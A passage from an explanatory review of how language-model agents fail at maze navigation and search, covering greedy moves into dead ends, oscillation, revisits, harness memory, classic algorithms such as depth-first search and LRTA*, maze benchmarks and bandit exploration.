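# How language-model agents fail at navigation and search: greedy moves, dead ends, oscillation and forgotten locations

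## What navigation and search require of an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model is repeatedly given a description of a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. Navigation means getting from one place to another, and search means finding something whose location the agent does not know. Researchers mostly study both in simulation, using grid mazes, houses full of drawers and cupboards, text adventures and video games. Conventional programs handle many of these tasks easily. The basic method dates from the nineteenth century, when the French engineer Charles Pierre Trémaux worked out how a walker can always find the way out of a maze by marking its passages.

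Language-model agents have often done worse than Trémaux's walker. They step toward the goal into a dead end, move back and forth between two rooms, try the same locked door repeatedly, or reopen a cupboard that was empty ten moves ago. Sometimes this happens because the model cannot plan. It can also happen because the model forgets something or fails to act on what it has just correctly written down, or because the software around the model has deleted a fact the model needed.

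Small artificial maps help to separate these causes, because an observer knows exactly what the agent could have known at each step. They also resemble practical tasks. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built grid worlds where the space is partly unseen and some tasks must be done before others, a structure they also see in programming and office automation.

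### The loop around the model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's programming agent Codex runs on, and an agent in a maze uses the same one. The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from the instructions, the available actions and the task. It sends this to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for an action, such as running a command. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting actions.

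In a maze the actions are simpler. In the grid worlds that Park and colleagues built, at each turn the agent reads its coordinates, the contents of its cell and the open directions, then replies with one direction. A model may write out its reasoning before replying, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Codex sends that reasoning back to the model at the next step along with the earlier actions, but other software may drop the reasoning.

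Codex does not rely on the server to remember earlier requests. Each request is "stateless", in Bolin's term, and carries the whole conversation so far. The agent's only record of where it has been is therefore its prompt, which has a maximum length, the context window. An agent that takes hundreds of actions may fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. This is sensible, but it can lose details the agent needs. In a maze, for example, a summary might keep "explored the east side" but omit "the passage at (3,0) is closed", which the agent needs to choose a route.

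The usual word for this surrounding software is *harness*. The definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the software stores state, how observations come back and when the run may stop. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together. A poor score in a maze is therefore a result for that combination, and the same model can succeed in a different harness.

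The guide also recommends several trials per task because a model's outputs vary from run to run. This variation limits the conclusions one can draw from a single dramatic log. Park and colleagues found that the same agent could take substantially different paths on different runs even with the temperature, the usual control on randomness, set to zero.

### Seeing the map and seeing only the next cell

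An agent with *full observability* sees the whole map, while one with *partial observability* sees only what is near it. Park and colleagues use partially observable grids, in which the agent learns what a cell contains only by stepping onto it. A cell is *observed* once the agent has stood on it, *unobserved* if it borders an observed cell but the agent has not yet entered it, and *unknown* otherwise.

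Whether a wrong turn counts as a mistake depends on how much of the map the agent can see. If it sees the whole map, a bad route is a failure of computation, because a shortest-path algorithm could have found a good one before the first move. An agent that sees only the next cell can't know about a wall four cells away until it moves closer. Researchers call moving to gather information *exploration* and using what the agent already knows *exploitation*. Some wrong turns are an unavoidable part of exploration. Partial observability also makes memory more important, because a wall the agent saw at step 3 may not appear in the observation at step 30.

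### Four patterns in a log of moves

Suppose an observer has a log with one line per step: where the agent stood, what it tried and what came of it.

A *greedy move into a dead end* begins at a junction, where the agent picks the move that looks best now, for instance because it most shortens the distance to the goal. A few steps later, the log shows the agent going back through the same cells in reverse order. In a maze, the agent loses only the moves there and back. In some puzzles the dead end is final (a crate pushed into a corner may never come out again), and the log shows a lack of further progress instead of a return. The greedy choice is an error if the agent had the information to know better, but under partial observability it often did not.

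*Oscillation* is movement back and forth between a few places without learning anything new. A log of it shows A, B, A, B, with no new cell, new object or change in the world between repetitions. A single return doesn't count as oscillation. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent in an already explored corridor that steps from the middle cell to one side, back, to the other side, and back again. They allow one step in each direction and count the first error at the third visit to the middle.

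A *repeated failed action* is the easiest failure to spot. The agent tries the same action from the same place and fails again, although nothing has happened in between that could have changed the outcome. Trying a locked door a second time counts, unless the agent has picked up a key since the first attempt.

A *forgotten location* is a place that the agent has already searched and now searches again as if for the first time. The agent may visit a dozen other places between the two searches, so an observer has to compare the step with all earlier steps, not just the last few lines of the log.

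A revisit alone doesn't show that an agent has failed. Exploring a maze with dead ends requires walking some passages twice, and *backtracking*, the deliberate return to an earlier junction to try an untried exit, looks like failure until the agent takes that exit. Park and colleagues illustrate this with two logs. In one, the agent goes from (−1,0) through (0,0) to (1,0), returns to (0,0) and then turns off to (0,1), which it hasn't visited before. In the other, it starts the same way but backs out all the way to (−1,0), then goes through (0,0) to (1,0) again, a branch it had already exhausted. Because the logs differ only after the first three moves, Park and colleagues' "stale score", a running count of surplus loops, crossings and visits, tolerates some backtracking before it registers an error.

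An agent may also go back to use something. In the same grid worlds, it can find a task before it meets the conditions for completing it, so it must meet them elsewhere and return. A useful test for any revisit is whether it let the agent do something it could not have done without returning.

### A corridor that ends in a wall

The following map has thirteen open cells. The agent starts at S (0,0), and the goal G is at (5,0). A corridor runs east from S to (3,0) and ends at a wall at (4,0). The only route to G goes up to (0,2), east to (5,2) and down to (5,0), which takes nine moves.

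```
y=2    .  .  .  .  .  .
y=1    .  #  #  #  #  .
y=0    S  .  .  .  #  G
x=     0  1  2  3  4  5
```

Suppose an agent has no memory and always steps to the open neighbour with the smallest grid distance to the goal, which is the number of columns plus rows still to cover. At the start the distance is 5. Moving east would reduce it to 4 and moving up would increase it to 6, so the agent goes east. It continues east for the same reason until it reaches (3,0), where the distance is 2. The only open neighbour there is (2,0), at distance 3, so it steps back. At (2,0) it compares (1,0), at distance 4, with (3,0), at distance 2, and returns to (3,0), so it keeps moving between these two cells for ever.

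Suppose the agent's choice depends only on the cell it occupies, with no randomness, and the map stays fixed. If the agent is on the same cell at steps 10 and 14, it makes the same choice both times and then repeats the same four moves forever. The goal cannot be on this loop, because the agent would already have stopped there. Since the map has thirteen cells, such an agent either reaches the goal within twelve moves or never reaches it.

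The argument doesn't fully apply to language-model agents, for two reasons. The first is that they act partly at random. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) has to include a random term when it describes a coding agent as a function of its instructions and data. But randomness alone helps little. Suppose the agent in the corridor takes the greedy step nine times in ten and the other exit, where there is one, the tenth time. It then needs 16,400 moves on average just to get from the start to (0,2), because it has to take the non-greedy exit at both (0,0) and (0,1), and each greedy step there takes it back toward the wall.

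The other way out is to use history. If the prompt includes earlier moves, it differs between the first and second visits, which gives the model grounds to choose differently. The model may still repeat its earlier choice, and the positions alone won't explain why. Suppose a log shows an agent moving back and forth between (2,0) and (3,0). The same moves could have several causes. If the prompt contained the whole map and the model went east anyway, it planned badly. If the harness cut the early observations from the prompt, the fault lies in how the agent was run. If the observations were still in the prompt but the model's reasoning treated (3,0) as unexplored, the model failed to remember, or at least to use the record it had. If the reasoning stated that the corridor was closed and the next action was "right", the model had the knowledge but didn't act on it.

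### Two ways out with a record

Depth-first search needs only a visited record, meaning any list or map of the places the agent has been. The agent takes an exit to an unvisited cell if there is one, and otherwise goes back the way it came. In the corridor, an agent that tries the exit nearest the goal first walks three cells east, finds nothing unvisited, walks three cells back and then follows the long route for nine moves, for a total of 15. An agent that happened to try "up" first would need only nine. The record doesn't improve the agent's first guess, but it prevents the agent from repeating a wrong one.

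Depth-first search crosses each passage at most twice. The agent first goes through a passage to reach a new cell. It then searches every new cell it can reach from there and comes back through the passage only when none are left. Its record now covers the far side, so it has no reason to enter again. If the maze has loops, some passages lead to cells the agent has already seen. It either skips such a passage or looks in and turns back, which still makes at most two crossings. The corridor map has twelve passages, so searching all of it takes at most 24 moves.

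The computer scientist Richard Korf found a different remedy, one that keeps the greedy rule and corrects the numbers it relies on. Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, a conference paper from 1988, presented an algorithm called Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*. The agent stores an estimate *h* of the remaining distance for each cell, starting here from the grid distance. At each step it looks at the neighbours, adds the cost of one move to each neighbour's estimate and goes to the cell with the lowest total. Before it leaves, it raises the estimate of its present cell to that total if the total is higher:

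*h*(*s*) ← max { *h*(*s*), min over neighbours *s′* of [1 + *h*(*s′*)] }

On the corridor map nothing changes until the agent reaches the wall.

| Move | Agent at | Lowest total | Estimate before → after | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 5 | 5 → 5 | (1,0) |
| 2 | (1,0) | 4 | 4 → 4 | (2,0) |
| 3 | (2,0) | 3 | 3 → 3 | (3,0) |
| 4 | (3,0) | 4 | 2 → 4 | (2,0) |
| 5 | (2,0) | 5, a tie | 3 → 5 | (1,0) |
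| 6 | (1,0) | 6, a tie | 4 → 6 | (0,0) |
| 7 | (0,0) | 7, a tie | 5 → 7 | (0,1) |

At move 4 the agent works out that (3,0) cannot be two moves from the goal, since its only neighbour is at least three moves away. This removes the preference for (3,0) that kept the memoryless agent in the trap. In the table, the agent breaks each tie in favour of the way out and reaches the goal in 15 moves, as depth-first search did. If it breaks every tie in favour of the cell nearer the goal, it re-enters the corridor several times and needs 35 moves. The first six moves of that longer run are identical to those of the agent that never gets out. An observer who sees only positions would call both runs oscillation, although one agent revises its estimates on every pass.

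Real traps can be worse, because the agent has to raise its estimates across a whole region. *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2014) includes a trace on a small grid in which LRTA* makes 26 moves to reach a cell two columns away, behind a wall, though the trace contains a six-move route to it. The number of moves in such a region grows in proportion to its size.

Korf proved that the agent eventually gets out. The value it writes into the cell it leaves is always larger than the value of the cell it enters, so each trip round a cycle raises the lowest estimate on that cycle. If the agent kept circling, the estimates would grow without limit, and the exit would eventually look better than the next cell of the cycle. The proof assumes that the map is finite, every move has a positive cost and the goal is reachable from everywhere. The last condition rules out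 one-way dead ends, which an agent cannot escape by updating its estimates.

LRTA* decides quickly but travels much farther than an agent that plans ahead. Bulitko and Lee (2011), in *Learning in Real-Time Search*, compared it with an agent that keeps a map and plans complete routes with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. They used 1,000 problems on five maps from commercial video games, which the agents did not know at first, and restarted each agent until it had nothing left to learn. LRTA* made its first move after 0.05 milliseconds, compared with 3.09 for the planner, but its total travel averaged 9,346, compared with 159. That tradeoff might suit a game that has to steer hundreds of characters. It looks much less attractive for a language-model agent, where every move requires a call to the model.

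### What planning adds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models amounts to a greedy policy. At each state, the model picks the action with the best immediate score, however carefully it worked out that score. They prove that for any such scoring method, there are environments where the greedy agent gets no reward while a better route gives an arbitrarily large one. They argue that planning also requires simulating what follows each action, passing the value of the eventual outcome back to the first decision, and committing only to the next move before planning again.

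The proof is sound for agents that score one step at a time, but a given language model may not be such an agent. A model that writes "east is closed at (4,0), so go up first" has looked ahead within its reasoning, which the loop allows. The claim that reasoning is greedy choice is best read as a hypothesis about how models tend to behave, which evidence from particular tasks can support or undermine.

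The corridor also shows how much lookahead is enough. Suppose the memoryless agent has the map and can simulate routes of a fixed length without doubling back. It rejects routes that get stuck and compares the rest by moves made plus grid distance remaining. With three moves of lookahead it still goes east, because (3,0) is the best-scoring position it can foresee. With four it finds that the corridor ends, and goes up to (0,1) instead. When it plans again from there, four moves reach only as far as (3,0), so the corridor looks open again and the agent steps back down. It then moves between (0,0) and (0,1) forever, so the extra lookahead has only shifted the oscillation to the corridor's entrance. Six moves of lookahead are enough on this map, but a longer corridor would need more.

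Bulitko and Lee found a similar but weaker effect. When they let LRTA* look nine moves ahead, its total travel cost fell from 9,346 to 4,423, still much higher than that of the agent with a map.

An agent that keeps a list of untried exits doesn't depend on any horizon. When it reaches the wall at (3,0), the list has one entry, (0,1), and the visited record contains the way there, so the agent has nothing to rediscover. In a larger maze, the list also lets the agent head for the nearest or most promising exit, whereas plain depth-first search returns to the most recent one. One of the harnesses that Park and colleagues built gives the model such a list at every turn, together with the visited cells and the known obstacles. Every item in the list follows from observations the model has already received.

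Finally, an agent on an unknown map has to plan with guesses and revise them when they prove wrong. In the standard procedure, which Bulitko and Lee describe, the agent assumes that every unseen cell is free, plans a complete route and follows it until something blocks the way. It then records the obstacle and plans again from where it stands. In the corridor, the first plan is five moves long and runs straight through the wall. At (3,0) the agent learns that (4,0) is blocked and drops the rest of the plan. The new plan is twelve moves long, and its first three moves lead away from the goal.

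## Text mazes: revisiting cells that are listed in the prompt

Depth-first search needs a record of the positions already visited, and the harness in the main experiment here gave the language model that record by copying every earlier position into the prompt. The experiment followed two earlier lines of work, on planning routes from a written description and on carrying out a search step by step.

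*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested whether eight models, including GPT-4, could find routes through small networks of rooms described in words. The models did fairly well when the description already included whole routes. In networks built from dense clusters of rooms, they invented doors, took needlessly long routes or went round in loops. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest way to a room one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at temperature zero, and its success rate never rose above 10% at higher temperatures. More than 20% of its four-step plans used a connection that did not exist. Yet the models could list the connections correctly when asked, so their failure was in building a route from them.

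The models wrote those complete plans in one go, whereas *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024) made the test interactive. At each step, the model saw only the edges leading from its current node in an eight-node graph and chose one to follow, for at most 20 moves. In one version, the prompt explained depth-first search. In the other, the model played an explorer who had to visit every cave in as few steps as possible, and the prompt named no algorithm. GPT-4-Turbo left 3% of the nodes unvisited in the first version and 23% in the second. It was much better at following depth-first search than at working out that the cave task called for it.

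Some of the weaker models' low scores had little to do with navigation. Llama2-7B left 58% of the nodes unvisited and Vicuna-13B 66%, but they seem to have failed differently. Yang and colleagues also added up the unvisited share after every move, and the total was 3.73 for Llama2-7B and 13.23 for Vicuna-13B. Llama2-7B's total suggests runs of about six moves, and weak models often ended a run early by giving an invalid reply. Vicuna-13B must have made at least 15 moves on average to reach its total, and it moved among fewer than three nodes.

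One wrong move also made later ones more likely. When Yang and colleagues corrected each wrong move before asking for the next, even Llama2-7B followed the algorithm at about 71% of steps. Including complete example runs in the prompt helped most models. With seven examples, the share of the caves that Gemini-Pro left unvisited fell from 22% to 4%, but Llama2-13B got worse at the version with the algorithm spelled out.

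### MazeEval: a full travel log in every prompt

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight models on mazes from 5×5 to 15×15 cells, with five mazes at each size. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one route leads from start to goal. At each step the prompt gave the model's coordinates, the goal's coordinates and the number of cells the model could move in each direction before hitting a wall. It also included a log of every position so far, with the distances given there and the move the model made. The model moved by calling a function with one of the four compass directions.

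A run failed if the model visited the same cell ten times or made more than 3*n*² moves in an *n*×*n* maze. The prompt included a warning about the ten-visit rule and advice not to get stuck in loops.

The log records the walls the agent saw as well as the cells it visited. In the sample prompt that Einarsson prints, the agent has made five moves and stands at (0,3), on the western edge of the maze, with open passages to the north and south. (The second coordinate grows toward the south.) The agent has just left (0,2), the next cell north, and has never entered (0,1), the cell beyond that. It can work out that (0,1) is a dead end without going there, because it saw a wall to the south at (0,0) and a wall to the west at (1,1), and the edge of the maze closes the remaining side. The way on is therefore south. But the model has to combine those entries itself, because the log is chronological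 and doesn't list untried exits.

The sample prompt also confusingly gives the view to the north as "2 cells (to cell (0, 2))", although two cells north of (0,3) is (0,1). The cell in brackets seems to be the one a single move would reach. If every model was given this format, it can't explain why one succeeded where the others failed, though it may have made some of them fail a few more mazes.

The table gives the largest size at which each model solved at least one of the five mazes. Einarsson stopped testing a model at the first size where it failed all five.

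| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 (largest tested) | 15 (largest tested) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | none |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved every maze in the main test. In a further trial it solved a 30×30 maze in both languages and failed a 40×40 maze in both, but cost prevented testing five mazes at those sizes, so the limit is only approximate. Its routes were also direct, with the shortest route averaging between 89% and 100% of the length of the one o3 took. An agent without a map has to guess at some junctions, so o3 must have had some luck or used the wall distances very well.

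The other models revisited cells more often as the mazes grew. Claude Opus 4 returned to an already visited cell 6.8 times per maze at 5×5 and 68.6 times at 12×12. These models rarely walked into walls, averaging 0.8 collisions even in failed runs, so they generally read the current distances correctly. They had trouble choosing among the open directions.

Einarsson ran the same mazes in English and Icelandic, translating the instructions and the names of the directions. The largest maze solved was three or four sizes smaller in Icelandic for three models, and at most one size smaller for the rest. Across all models the English advantage was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but no single model's gap was significant after Einarsson corrected for making eight comparisons. He attributes the difference to the smaller amount of Icelandic text in training. The gap is evidence against a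 fixed limit on the size of maze these models can solve. Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least one 12×12 maze in English but no 9×9 maze in Icelandic, although the coordinates and walls were the same.

### What the tenth visit proves

Every failed run in MazeEval ended when the model visited a cell for the tenth time, and none ran out of moves. Einarsson concludes that the models cannot keep track of visited locations even though their history is in the prompt.

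The stopping rules made this result likely for almost any kind of failure, so the label that all the failures share reveals little about their causes. An agent that moves back and forth between two cells makes its tenth visit to the first one after 18 moves, well before the 243-move limit in a 9×9 maze. Larger loops take longer but usually end the same way. To use all 3*n*² moves without visiting any cell ten times, an agent has to spread its moves over more than a third of the maze. One that gets stuck in a smaller area, for whatever reason, will trigger the ten-visit rule first.

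Ten visits are still far too many for a systematic search. In a maze without loops, depth-first search visits a cell once on arrival and again each time it returns from one of the other exits. A cell has at most four exits, so it gets at most four visits, or five if the search starts there. The search takes fewer than 2*n*² moves, well within the limit, so Trémaux's walker would have solved every maze in the benchmark. By its tenth visit to a cell, an agent has crossed at least one of the cell's passages five or more times, whereas depth-first search crosses each passage at most twice.

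So the models searched badly even though the harness had kept the facts they needed. But visit counts can't show whether a model overlooked an entry in the log, misjudged which exits were untried or kept heading toward the goal's coordinates. Distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence, such as the agent's answers to direct questions about its surroundings.

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) gave three older chat models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) loop-free mazes as complete lists of open cells. In 10×10 mazes, the models picked the right branch 48% of the time when asked about a single junction, but at only 30% of the junctions they reached when writing out a whole route. In 30×30 mazes, the figures were 40% and 12%. After reaching a dead end, the models backed out and took another branch in at most 2% of cases.

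Jiang and colleagues then had a conventional program move the agent through the corridors and prompt the model for decisions. Each prompt listed the model's past junction choices and the dead-end branches it had found. GPT-4o solved 8% of the 7×7 mazes with a generic prompt, and 94% when the prompt labeled each junction and the program also moved the agent back out of dead ends.

The record was available in both versions, so having it was clearly not enough. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the clearer prompt from that of the automatic retreat, which carries out much of a depth-first search. GPT-4o made about 16 junction decisions per maze on routes with roughly four or five junctions, so the program may have corrected many wrong turns.

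### A map with no trail on it

Unlike the models in MazeEval, which had a log but no map, the nine models in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) had a map and almost no log. The map is a 19×21 grid of text characters in which a question mark stands for an unknown cell. Each move uncovers the 5×5 square around the agent, and uncovered cells stay visible in all later prompts. The prompt contains the current map, the previous one and the last move, but the map doesn't mark where the agent has been. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the history short because longer ones had led to looping and distraction.

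The agent in this setup is much like the memoryless agent in the corridor. When it is in an area with nothing left to uncover, the map stops changing, and successive prompts differ in little more than the agent's position, its last move and the step number. The map still contains enough information for a systematic search, because the agent can always head for the nearest reachable question mark.

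In the exploration task, the agent had to uncover the whole grid within 400 moves. In the navigation task, it had to reach a goal whose position it knew from the start. Both tasks used three layouts. The easy one has a single barrier, the medium one has a winding channel with side bays that look promising but lead nowhere, and the hard one is a nearly symmetrical maze with dead ends. The shortest routes to the goal are 24 to 26 moves long. The table shows results for prompts without worked examples.

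| Agent | Grid uncovered, %: easy / medium / hard | Goal reached, %: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 54 / 46 / 36 | 8 / 3 / 8 |
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 / 89 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 / 99.5 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 99 / 63 | 100 / 0 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 / 42 / 43 | 30 / 0 / 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53 / 23 / 29 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 43 / 23 / 26 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
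| Gemma-3-27B | 40 / 17 / 21 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 / 16 / 16 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-Large | 30 / 29 / 29 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Among the reasoning models Sandfuchs and colleagues tested, only GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reliably completed the navigation task on all three layouts. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B mostly failed, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning models in general are reliable at the task. Even GPT-5 took 48 moves on the medium layout, nearly twice as many as the shortest route.

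GPT-5-mini uncovered 99% of the medium layout when asked to explore it, but never reached the goal there when asked to navigate. It could evidently get around the layout, so knowing the goal's position may have made it do worse, perhaps by drawing it into the bays.

### A preference for up and right

In exploration without examples, all six non-OpenAI models uncovered less of the easy and medium layouts than an agent making random moves. Sandfuchs and colleagues attribute much of this to a preference for moving up and right. The preference was strongest in the models that did worse than random and in the exploration task, which had no goal that could explain it. The models weren't copying the prompt either, since its only sample reply was "down".

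A preference like this does little harm in open space. In a corner with walls above and to the right, both favoured moves fail and the agent stays where it is. If it steps left or down, it follows the preference straight back. By then it has uncovered everything near the corner, so it sees nothing new on the map that would lead it to leave. Sandfuchs and colleagues call these "death loops", and some lasted more than 100 steps. On the easy layout, many agents got trapped in the upper right corner after uncovering 30% to 45% of the grid. The medium layout has such a corner early on, where an obstacle meets the outer wall, and agents trapped there had uncovered only 16% to 25%.

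Similar preferences appear outside mazes. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, with reasoning suppressed, and asked each question 50 times. The models persistently favoured particular positions, numbers or visual patterns. Many preferences changed with the language of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered "tails" to a simulated coin toss in English and usually "heads" in French. If models also favour different directions in English and Icelandic, that might explain part of the gap in MazeEval. Counting how often each model chose each direction in the two languages would test this.

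The random agent did better than many models because it had no preference for particular moves that could trap it. On the corridor map from the previous section, an agent that chooses among the open exits with equal probability takes 16 moves on average to get from the start to (0,2), compared with 16,400 for the mostly greedy agent. The unbiased agent reaches the goal after 135 moves on average, without memory or a plan.

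Sandfuchs and colleagues also ran every test with five worked examples in the prompt, one for each direction and one showing a collision with a wall. The examples weakened the preference for moving right and reduced collisions. On the easy layout, GPT-5-mini's average route to the goal shrank from 60 moves to 28 and Gemma's from 106 to 37. QwQ-32B uncovered 68% of the medium layout, up from 23%.

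Other models did worse with the examples. Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on the easy layout fell from 100% to 38%, and GPT-OSS-120B's coverage of the hard layout fell from 59% to 45%. Sandfuchs and colleagues suggest that examples mainly trigger planning in reasoning models. The navigation results partly fit this explanation, but in exploration, three models that are not reasoning models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral) improved on all three layouts. A simpler explanation for those gains is that the examples interrupted a repetitive behaviour.

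### A random walk as the baseline

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, also used a random walk for comparison, on much smaller mazes. The agent has to find a key, open a treasure chest with it and leave through the only exit. It knows the size of the grid and its starting position, and learns everything else from messages, such as that a wall blocked its move. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the agent downstream or pits that move it to another pit. The prompt contains every earlier action and message. Unlike in MazeEval, the agent must work out its current position itself.

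Potapov ran each model 100 times on each of seven groups of mazes. The table shows three groups, with step limits he considers twice what a person would reasonably need.

| Mazes | Step limit | Random walk, % | GPT-4o Mini, % | GPT-5 Mini, % | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, % | MiniMax M2.7, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, key and chest only | 70 | 24 | 11 | 65 | 79 | 28 |
| 4×4, key and chest only | 160 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 17 |
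| 5×4, with rivers and pits | 200 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4o Mini scored below the random walk in all seven groups, though by less than two percentage points in one of them. The other models usually beat the random walk on the smallest mazes but lost their advantage as the mazes became larger and more complex. A success rate of 28% in a 3×3 maze is only four percentage points above the 24% that an agent moving at random would achieve.

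In a few runs on the 5×4 mazes, the stronger models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded about 30% and 40% of the time. When Potapov had them write notes about their position and plans before each move, the rates rose to 60% and 70%. The lighter models solved none of these mazes, even with notes.

Potapov infers that the models do not build this information internally while reading the history, since otherwise writing it down would add nothing. But writing notes also gives a model more text to reason in before it moves, so the gain doesn't show whether the problem was memory or reasoning. The models were not missing information, because every fact in the notes followed from the history. Summaries and maps kept by the harness can also help.

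### The same maze for people, mice and a model

*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model with people and mice, rather than with a random walk that uses no intelligence. The study builds on an earlier experiment in which mice explored a maze of repeatedly forking corridors in complete darkness and learned the way to a water spout. People explored a virtual version in which they could see only one and a half tiles ahead. In an hour, the 17 people collected an average of 16.4 rewards, close to the average of 18.6 for the 10 mice. Neither group had prior training in the task, and both found their way home faster than they had found the reward, even on the first trip.

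OpenAI's o1-mini received a text description of what lay directly in front of it, behind it and to its left and right, and could step or turn. It collected no rewards. Many junctions look alike in a symmetrical maze, so an agent has to count its steps and turns to know which one it has reached. When Guimarães and colleagues added its coordinates and orientation to the prompt, o1-mini collected a few rewards in 600 steps, still fewer than people and mice averaged over a comparable span. At least part of its difficulty was therefore in keeping track of its position, which the harness did for the models in MazeEval and the 5×5-window study.

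The run ended at 600 steps because the full history had filled the model's prompt. It took about seven hours and cost $15. A small neural network trained by trial and error on the same maze also collected nothing when it was given only local views. When it was given coordinates, it learned the best route in 100,000 steps, which took about a minute on one graphics processor. Mice and people needed far fewer attempts, but the small network was by far the cheapest solution for a fixed maze that can be simulated.

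### Newer models

Models from 2026 do well on mazes they can see in full. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of mazes shown as images by converting each image into a grid and working through possible paths in text. Models still make familiar mistakes when they can see only part of a maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracking needlessly and moving toward known dead ends.

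Even when models can see the whole maze, their success depends a lot on whether the harness also describes it in words. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B on mazes with keys, doors and switches. In preliminary tests, the three models together solved 27 of 45 runs with both a picture and a text description, and 5 of 45 with the picture alone. The researchers used only pictures in their main test to see whether models could infer the effects of their actions from them, and the models solved 6 of 150 runs.

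The failures differed by model. In failed runs, 91% of Claude's last 30 actions were attempts to drive forward into a wall. The models in MazeEval seldom made this mistake when they could read distances as numbers. Kimi's revisits rose from 2.7% of its actions in the first quarter of a run to 21.2% in the last quarter. Its prompt included the current image, the images from the previous three steps, and a summary of events such as opened doors. Unlike the models in MazeEval, it had no list of earlier positions.

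## Greedy choice when there is no map

An agent in a maze can explore badly because it has lost track of its position. The *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", has no positions to track. In each round the agent picks one of several options and receives a random reward whose average it doesn't know. It sees only the reward of the option it picked. Every option is available in every round, so the agent never has to travel back to one.

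Researchers score the agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses on average by not always picking the best option. If μ\* is the average reward of the best option and μ(*a*ₜ) that of the option picked in round *t*, the regret after *T* rounds is

*L*(*T*) = E [ Σ (μ\* − μ(*a*ₜ)) ], summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

Suppose three buttons each pay 1 or nothing. A and C pay 40% of the time, and B pays 60% of the time. The agent presses each button once and only A pays, so the averages so far are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. A greedy agent always picks the option with the highest average, so it now presses A. A's average will drift down toward 0.4, but it can never reach 0 because of that first payment. The agent therefore never presses B again, and B's average stays at 0. After 100 rounds the regret is 19.8, and every further hundred rounds add 20. The agent gets stuck like this in about 26% of runs,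 when B fails on its first press and at least one of the others pays.

The standard remedy is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. It picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is infinite for an untried option, so the agent begins by trying everything once. In the example, the values in round 4 are 2.67 for A and 1.67 for the others, and the agent presses A. If A fails, its value drops to 1.77 while B and C rise to 1.79, so the agent goes back to one of them in round 5. Even if A paid every time, the agent would leave it in round 8. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates the classic theorem that UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

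The greedy agent in the corridor made a different mistake. It relied on the distance to a visible goal, which it knew before moving, and it oscillates. The button-presser has only averages from a few of its own trials, and it doesn't switch to B because it never gets any evidence about B. A map would help the corridor agent, but the button-presser needs to press B more times.

Both agents judge a move by how good it looks now and ignore what it might reveal. Both remedies make neglected options look better by comparison. LRTA\* raises the estimates of visited cells, and UCB gives each option a bonus that shrinks each time the option is tried.

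Language models can explore badly even without a goal to distract them. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps in three environments with no task, and they still missed many of the important places and objects. Distraction by a known goal, which may have misled GPT-5-mini in the 5×5-window study, is therefore not the only cause of poor exploration.

### GPT-4 and five buttons

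Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The main problem lasted 100 rounds and had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The 32 prompt designs differed in the story (buttons or advertisements), in whether they hinted at the need to explore, and in whether they listed every past round or gave a count and average for each button. They also differed in whether the model named one button or gave probabilities, and in whether it reasoned first or answered directly.

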